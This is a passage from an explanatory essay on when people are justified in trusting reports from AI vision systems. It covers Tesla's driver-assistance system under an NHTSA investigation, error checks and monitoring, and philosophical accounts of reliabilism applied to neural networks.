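A short calculation shows how a maker could use such distances. A car travelling at speed *v*, with a reaction time *t* and braking at a rate *a*, needs this much road to stop:

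stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2a)

A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) needs 109 metres to stop, assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking of 7 metres per second squared. If the system can detect a stopped car only 60 metres ahead in haze, alerting the driver on detection is too late. The system would have to recognise the haze earlier or keep the speed below about 73 km/h. But the 60-metre range would also have to hold for grey cars, motorcycles and overturned lorries, and showing that would again require testing every combination.

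Tesla and its chief executive have described the system as having few limits. NHTSA asks Tesla to justify public statements including Elon Musk's claim that the system "can operate in all conditions" and a company post saying that it can drive in a whiteout. Another post argues that the fleet has driven so many miles that the system can react safely to any strange situation, however rare. Mileage adds rare examples to the training data, but it doesn't show that the network will handle a new one correctly.

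Tesla's answers to NHTSA's 24 requests were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those about the crashes and the driver alerts. The August deadline still applied to the requests about detection distances and unrecognised conditions. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash on 13 October, describes the investigation as covering 3,203,754 vehicles and lists no recall resulting from it. NHTSA has therefore raised concerns about a defect but has not established that one exists.

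### What developers warn about

Developers of general-purpose models publish warnings instead of error tolerances. In its 2025 guide for programmers, OpenAI warned that its vision models might give only approximate counts, could be inaccurate about precise positions such as those on a chessboard, and were not suitable for interpreting specialised medical images such as CT scans. Anthropic's and Google's guides gave similar warnings on all three.

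These warnings are worth reading because they match many of the weaknesses that independent tests have found. But the guides don't define how large an error "approximate" allows. When Astra counted 106 rings as 56, 78 and 121, all three answers were arguably approximate. Tasks missing from the list of weaknesses may also be unreliable, since the guides can't cover every detail a user might ask about. The warnings can also become too cautious as models improve. For example, Astra now matches people at describing positions in a flat picture.

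Tesla uses a camera inside the car to check that the driver is paying attention. Digital Trends reports that, according to the owner's manual, this monitoring won't activate in poor light or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Drivers often wear sunglasses in bright sun, when glare is also most likely to affect the outside cameras, so the monitoring can be off when the driver's attention matters most.

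### What a narrow task, monitoring and checks can do

Narrowing the task works best when the user controls the scene. A camera above a conveyor belt can photograph one type of bottle cap from a fixed distance, under its own lamp, in a box that keeps out daylight. The developer can collect training pictures that cover nearly all the variation, and the test pictures will closely resemble those taken in use. If the system judges 3,000 randomly chosen caps without an error, the factory can be fairly confident that the system's error rate is below 0.1%.

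The box and the lamp keep conditions within the limits here, whether or not the network could detect a change. The result is still an error rate, not a tolerance for each cap, and it applies only while conditions stay the same. If the supplier changes the colour of the caps, the factory needs a new test.

Ordinary programs can check some conditions before a picture reaches the network. A line of code can confirm that an image file arrived, which would prevent a model from describing a picture that nobody supplied. A slightly longer program can reject pictures that are almost entirely black, or in which glare has left a large share of the pixels at maximum brightness. These checks have designed domains because their limits are set on quantities that the program measures directly. But they can't detect when a clear, well-lit X-ray belongs to the wrong patient.

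Learned monitors can check for subtler problems, such as thin fog, but they are also trained on examples, so they have no designed domain either. NHTSA asks Tesla how much data it used to train two of its visibility programs, and how many conditions they caught, missed or flagged wrongly. It also asks about changes that reduced false alarms, and whether these caused the system to miss more real problems. An alert also helps only if the driver notices it. A 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA asks why.

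Monitoring a system in use can reveal that its accuracy has fallen. For example, an archive that uses a model to label photographs could have a person check 300 randomly chosen labels each month. If all 300 are right, the error rate that month was probably below 1%. Monitoring finds problems only after some errors have happened, so it suits an archive better than a car. It also depends on good records, and poor record-keeping was one of the weaknesses NHTSA found at Tesla.

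Output checks can be very effective when the content has built-in redundancy. If a vision-language model copies the 13 digits printed under a barcode, a program can run the same check-digit calculation as a barcode reader and reject any answer with a single wrong digit. GS1 UK's *What is a check digit?* describes the digit as a way to catch human errors, and the arithmetic works equally well on a model's errors. A program can also check whether the items on a transcribed invoice add up to its total.

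Passing the check is weaker evidence if the model may have invented the whole number. One in ten random numbers passes, and a model that has learned the rule could invent a valid number every time. Most content doesn't have this kind of redundancy. A report that a towel has a frayed corner contains nothing a program could check by arithmetic, so someone has to compare it with the picture.

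## When is someone justified in believing what such a system reports?

People can be justified in believing a report they can't check if the system is reliable for that kind of content on similar inputs. By that standard, a user of a good current system is usually justified in believing its report that a clear photograph contains a dog, but probably not its report that the dog has a torn ear. The standard comes from reliabilism, a theory of justification. The theory's hardest problem is to say which inputs count as similar.

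### Reliable processes and unreliable ranges

*Process reliabilism*, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that produces mostly true beliefs. Believers don't have to know that the process is reliable or how it works, so a child can be justified in believing what she sees. A justified belief can be false, since even a reliable process sometimes fails.

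Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, applies the theory to someone who can't see a picture and believes a program's report that it contains a dog. His argument runs as follows:

1. A belief is justified only if a reliable process produced it.
2. People sometimes form justified beliefs by accepting what an AI system reports.
3. Almost no such system is reliable over all its possible inputs.
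4. Describing the process more narrowly doesn't solve the problem.
5. Reliability must therefore be measured over only some of the possible inputs.

A sceptic could reject the second premise and conclude that nobody is justified in believing these systems. Buijsman replies that they do well in limited settings. For example, a simple model can predict house prices better than people, but only for the kinds of house it was trained on. Ordinary perception has limits too, so a sceptic who demanded reliability over all possible inputs would have to reject much of what people and animals perceive.

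He gives three reasons for the third premise. First, most possible images are meaningless static, and a classifier usually labels them anyway. Second, classifiers also get realistic pictures wrong, such as the rotated vehicles or a dragonfly on a yellow shovel that a network labelled a banana. Third, the world changes. Fraud detection programs had learned to treat a sudden purchase of garden equipment as suspicious, but such purchases stopped being a good sign of fraud during the pandemic.

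Buijsman proposes limiting the range of inputs used to judge reliability by content and by similarity to the actual input. For a report of a dog, the range includes pictures in which the system reports a dog and pictures that contain one. The limit on similarity matters because accuracy can vary widely within one kind of content. Some programs that classified people's gender from their faces were about 99% accurate for white men but only 65.3% accurate for the group on which they did worst, so a single score for all faces would mislead users about both groups.

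The range must also be reasonably large, and the system's accuracy within it must not be accidental. Training on similar inputs would help show that it isn't, but Buijsman leaves a full account of "non-accidental" to later work.

### A dog and its torn ear

Suppose a model is given a photograph of a dog on a sofa and reports that there is a dog and that the dog has a torn ear. The table gives invented results for each report, using 10,000 test photographs for each. Half of the photographs in the first column contain a dog. All of those in the second do, but only 1% of the dogs have a torn ear.

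| | "There is a dog" | "The dog has a torn ear" |
|---|---|---|
| Present and reported | 4,900 | 60 |
| Present but missed | 100 | 40 |
| Reported but absent | 100 | 99 |
| Correct over all photographs | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| Correct where the thing is present or reported | 96.1% | 30.2% |

The system looks equally reliable on both until its reliability is measured separately for each kind of content. This supports Buijsman's first restriction, since someone who relied on the overall score would trust the two reports equally.

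However, counting missed cases can make a trustworthy report look unreliable. A system that reported only 10 of the 100 torn ears, but never reported an intact ear as torn, would score 10% on Buijsman's range. Misses matter to someone who takes the absence of a report to mean that the ear is intact, but they are no reason to doubt a report that an ear is torn.

Similarity is harder to measure. One formula that Buijsman mentions compares two inputs variable by variable:

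distance = sum of (difference in each variable ÷ how much that variable typically varies)

This makes sense for a loan application, where the variables include age and income, but in a photograph the variables are pixels. Suppose the picture has 240,000 grey pixels, all with the same typical variation. Mending the dog's ear might change 300 pixels by 80 levels each, for a total of 24,000. Making the whole picture 10 levels brighter changes every pixel, for a total of 2,400,000. By this measure, the picture with the mended ear is 100 times closer to the original than the brighter picture is.

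A user would probably judge similarity by the breed, the pose and the lighting, but the network's accuracy may depend on other things, such as fine texture or the background. The developer knows more about the training pictures, but probably has no labels for torn ears. The person best placed to know would be someone who had tested the system on photographs of dogs with and without torn ears, taken in similar conditions.

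Reliabilism doesn't require the user to know any of this, so a user can be justified in believing the report about the dog and unjustified in believing the one about the ear, without being able to tell the difference. Buijsman accepts that someone may be blameless, or even rational, in trusting a system that is unreliable in the case at hand, although the resulting belief is unjustified. His theory explains what makes a belief justified, but users still need test results to decide what to believe.

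### Describing the process more narrowly

A reliabilist could describe the process as "believing this program's reports about dogs in clear daylight photographs" instead of limiting the range. This raises the question of which description to use, which philosophers call the *generality problem*.

Most of the solutions Buijsman considers classify a process by the believer's evidence, the mental steps involved or how people would ordinarily describe it. None of these separates clear pictures from strange ones if the user sees only the output, because in both cases the user has the program's output as evidence and accepts it.

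Another solution divides a process by every factor that affects its accuracy. Buijsman objects that this makes reliability trivial. Suppose someone multiplies two numbers by adding them. Among pairs of whole numbers from 1 to 10, adding gives the right product for one pair in 100, since 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 are both 4. From 1 to 3 it is right for one pair in nine, and for the pair 2 and 2 it is always right. If we can keep narrowing the process like this, every true belief comes from a perfectly reliable process and every false belief from one that is always wrong.

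That is a good objection to unlimited narrowing, but Buijsman's own range also needs a boundary, and "reasonably large" is too vague to set one. A test on daylight photographs of dogs gives the same score whether we call them a narrow process or a limited range. The advantage of his approach is that it rules out drawing the boundary around the cases the system happens to get right.

### Reliability in normal circumstances

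Peter Graham limits the range differently in *Epistemic Entitlement* (2012), using the idea of an *etiological function*, an effect that helps to explain why something persists. Pumping blood, for example, helps to explain why animals still have hearts. Graham argues that people are entitled to a belief when it comes from a normally functioning process that has forming true beliefs reliably as its function. He assesses reliability in normal circumstances, which are those in which the process acquired this function. A young bird that recognises its parents by a red spot on the beak can be reliable in the nest, even if painted cardboard would fool it in a laboratory.

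Training data is a poor standard for which circumstances count as normal for a trained network. Buijsman points out that the data can omit ordinary situations, such as a stop sign with tape on it, and we wouldn't want to excuse the network for failing there. The designers' intentions are no better as a standard, because designers may hope for far more than the system can do, or fail to foresee what it does well, as happened with the language model GPT-3.

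The theory must take account of the kind of content being reported, as well as whether the circumstances are normal. A dog on a sofa is about as normal as a picture can be, and the training data probably include many such pictures. But training may have done almost nothing to make reports about ears accurate, including a report that the dog has a torn ear.

### Evidence from outside the network

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed *computational reliabilism* in 2018 to explain how people can establish that a computer simulation is reliable. In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán extends it to machine learning. He argues that someone is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm tends to produce true outputs, and that researchers can establish this without tracing the calculation. They can look for *reliability indicators*: the algorithm's technical performance, the scientific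 practices behind its design and use, and scrutiny by the research community. People trust microscopes on a similar basis, which includes the laws of optics, the skill of the users and a community able to reject a bad observation.

High accuracy is not enough for justification on this view. Durán's example is a network from 2016 that sorted more than 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal" with an AUROC of 95.4%. When its makers retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result wasn't due to overfitting. Durán argues that they still weren't justified in believing that someone was a criminal based on the person's face.

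A reliabilist has another reason to agree. About 40% of the photographs showed wanted or convicted people. If criminals were much rarer where someone used the network, most of its flags could be false alarms, as with rare objects.

Grote and colleagues object that computational reliabilism assumes a well-ordered setting, in which experts already agree on how to use a model and judge its outputs. New systems often disrupt such agreement. Legal scholars, for example, still dispute how much judges should rely on algorithmic estimates of risk. The objection is even stronger for a report of a torn ear, because experts have no established practice for checking the many details that a general-purpose model might mention.

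*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) extends the theory to teams of people and AI systems, and counts public debate and stress-testing among the indicators. Both could help create the missing standards, but a user can't rely on them until they have taken place.

Durán also defends reliabilism against the problem of statistically insignificant but serious errors, such as a missing "not" in a dictated medical instruction. He proposes conditions meant to prevent such errors.

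### Neither an instrument nor an expert

In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) argues that scientists can be justified in trusting deep learning, but that none of their usual reasons for trusting other sources is enough.

- **A good track record.** A test may leave out unusual cases that are individually rare but common as a group. Networks with equally good scores can also behave differently in use.
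- **A physical instrument.** In a Geiger counter, radiation frees an electron from a gas, which frees more electrons until there is enough charge to detect. We trust the reading because a regular physical process connects it to the radiation. Duede argues that a network's output depends instead on a learned formula.
- **A theoretical instrument.** A computer simulation follows a procedure based on principles that scientists understand, much as a barcode reader follows the check-digit rule. Anyone with access to a network can inspect its calculations, but nobody can state the general principles behind them.
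- **An expert.** A physicist can accept a theorem without following the proof, because other mathematicians can check it. Even if a network has reasons for its outputs, other people can't evaluate them in this way.

Duede's contrast with physical instruments is less clear for a camera system, because a causal chain runs from a dog through the camera to the report. Not knowing how the network works doesn't settle the question either, since Galileo improved his telescopes without understanding the optics. A more important difference is that a few tests can establish the limits of a lens or thermometer, but not those of a network.

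The comparison with experts is more apt. A vision-language model can give reasons for an answer, but they may not show how it reached that answer, as with the coordinates that accompanied the wrong ring counts. Koskinen also argues, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science*, that the trust scientists place in one another is possible only with agents who can take responsibility for their choices.

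These differences don't show that every use of a network needs a new kind of justification. A factory that inspects one type of bottle cap under fixed lighting can rely mostly on test results, because its controls exclude most of the unusual cases that worry Duede. His argument is stronger for open-ended uses. For those, he sees promise in experiments on the networks themselves, though he accepts that the methods are not yet robust.

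### Is a wrong report a malfunction?

A barcode reader that outputs a number with an invalid check digit has malfunctioned, because its specification rules that number out. A wildlife classifier that labels a pronghorn in a forest as a deer may be carrying out its learned calculation perfectly, so whether it has malfunctioned depends on what determines its function.

If the classifier's function is what its designers intended, it has failed, because it was meant to name the species. But no part has broken, and there is no earlier working state to restore. If its function comes from training, it may be working normally. It has these weights because they reduced the loss on the training pictures, and using the forest as a cue helped reduce it.

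Graham's theory allows a process to err without malfunctioning. In *Why Should Warrant Persist in Demon Worlds?* (2020), he argues that a process that is reliable in normal conditions can still give a belief some support in abnormal ones, provided it is functioning normally. The bird that mistakes cardboard for its parent makes this kind of error.

A false report of a torn ear is even more clearly a false answer rather than a malfunction, since probably nobody designed or trained the system specifically to report torn ears. "Malfunction" better describes faults such as a damaged weight file or a program that loses the image before the model receives it. Engineers can fix those by restoring the intended behaviour, whereas most wrong reports require new training or limits on use.

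### Errors as artefacts

Some errors may resemble the distortions that other instruments produce. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) discusses adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a network. In a well-known case, researchers changed a picture of a panda so slightly that people couldn't see the difference, and a network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

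The features that lead networks to misclassify adversarial images carry real information about the labels. In experiments, networks trained only on adversarial images could classify new natural images well, and removing these features made networks harder to fool but less accurate. Researchers had first suspected that the errors came from random noise the networks had learned from their training pictures.

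Buckner suggests that some of the features these systems use could be *artefacts*, which are useful for prediction but come partly from the method of processing. A lens flare, for example, gives information about where a light is, but its shape and colour depend largely on the lens. Photographers know this and don't mistake the flare for an object in the scene.

Another example comes from building a signal out of waves. The sum

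(4/π) × (sin x + sin 3x ÷ 3 + sin 5x ÷ 5 + …)

approximates a signal that jumps between −1 and 1. Near each jump, the sum overshoots to about 1.18. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but doesn't remove it. An analyst can use it to locate the jump, but would be wrong to read it as the height of the signal.

Prior substitution could be understood similarly. When a model reports four legs on a five-legged puma, "four" is good evidence that the animal looks like a puma but poor evidence of how many legs are visible. A user who knows about this distortion can give the answer less weight.

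Buckner proposes classifying artefacts and tracing their causes, which has already worked for the checkerboard patterns in some generated images. He also suggests comparing different methods and testing whether a feature can be used to change the thing under study. However, agreement between similar networks may come from a shared artefact, since adversarial examples made for one network often fool others into giving the same wrong label.

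Some of the strange features that networks detect may be real features that people can't see, rather than artefacts. Similarly, many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see patterns in feathers that people can't. A person's failure to see something therefore doesn't prove that the network is wrong.

### What the report means

Whether a report is accurate also depends on what the report means. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a bank whose AI system gives a mortgage applicant, Lucie, a score of 550. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. Inspecting the network's roughly 150,000 connections doesn't answer her question, and the same program could have estimated political affiliation instead if it had been trained on different data.

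Cappelen and Dever defend an externalist account, in which meaning depends on facts outside the system. They start from the idea that the bank's program expresses something about credit risk because of its causal history, which includes training on millions of old cases that human assessors had scored.

A classifier can be wrong because people decide what its labels mean. People chose the label "deer" for pictures of deer, so applying it to a picture of a pronghorn is a mistake. If "deer" meant whatever caused the classifier to output "deer", the classifier could never be wrong.

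A system's training history can still leave it unclear what its output represents. Lucie's score might represent her creditworthiness or what a human assessor would have said about it. Similarly, the COCO annotators labelled a mouse and keyboard as a laptop. A network that copied them would correctly report what annotators say but not what was on the desk.

A vision-language model produces answers in ordinary language, so readers will take the words in their ordinary sense. In that sense, "The dog has a torn ear" is true only if the dog's ear is torn, even if no annotator labelled a torn ear.
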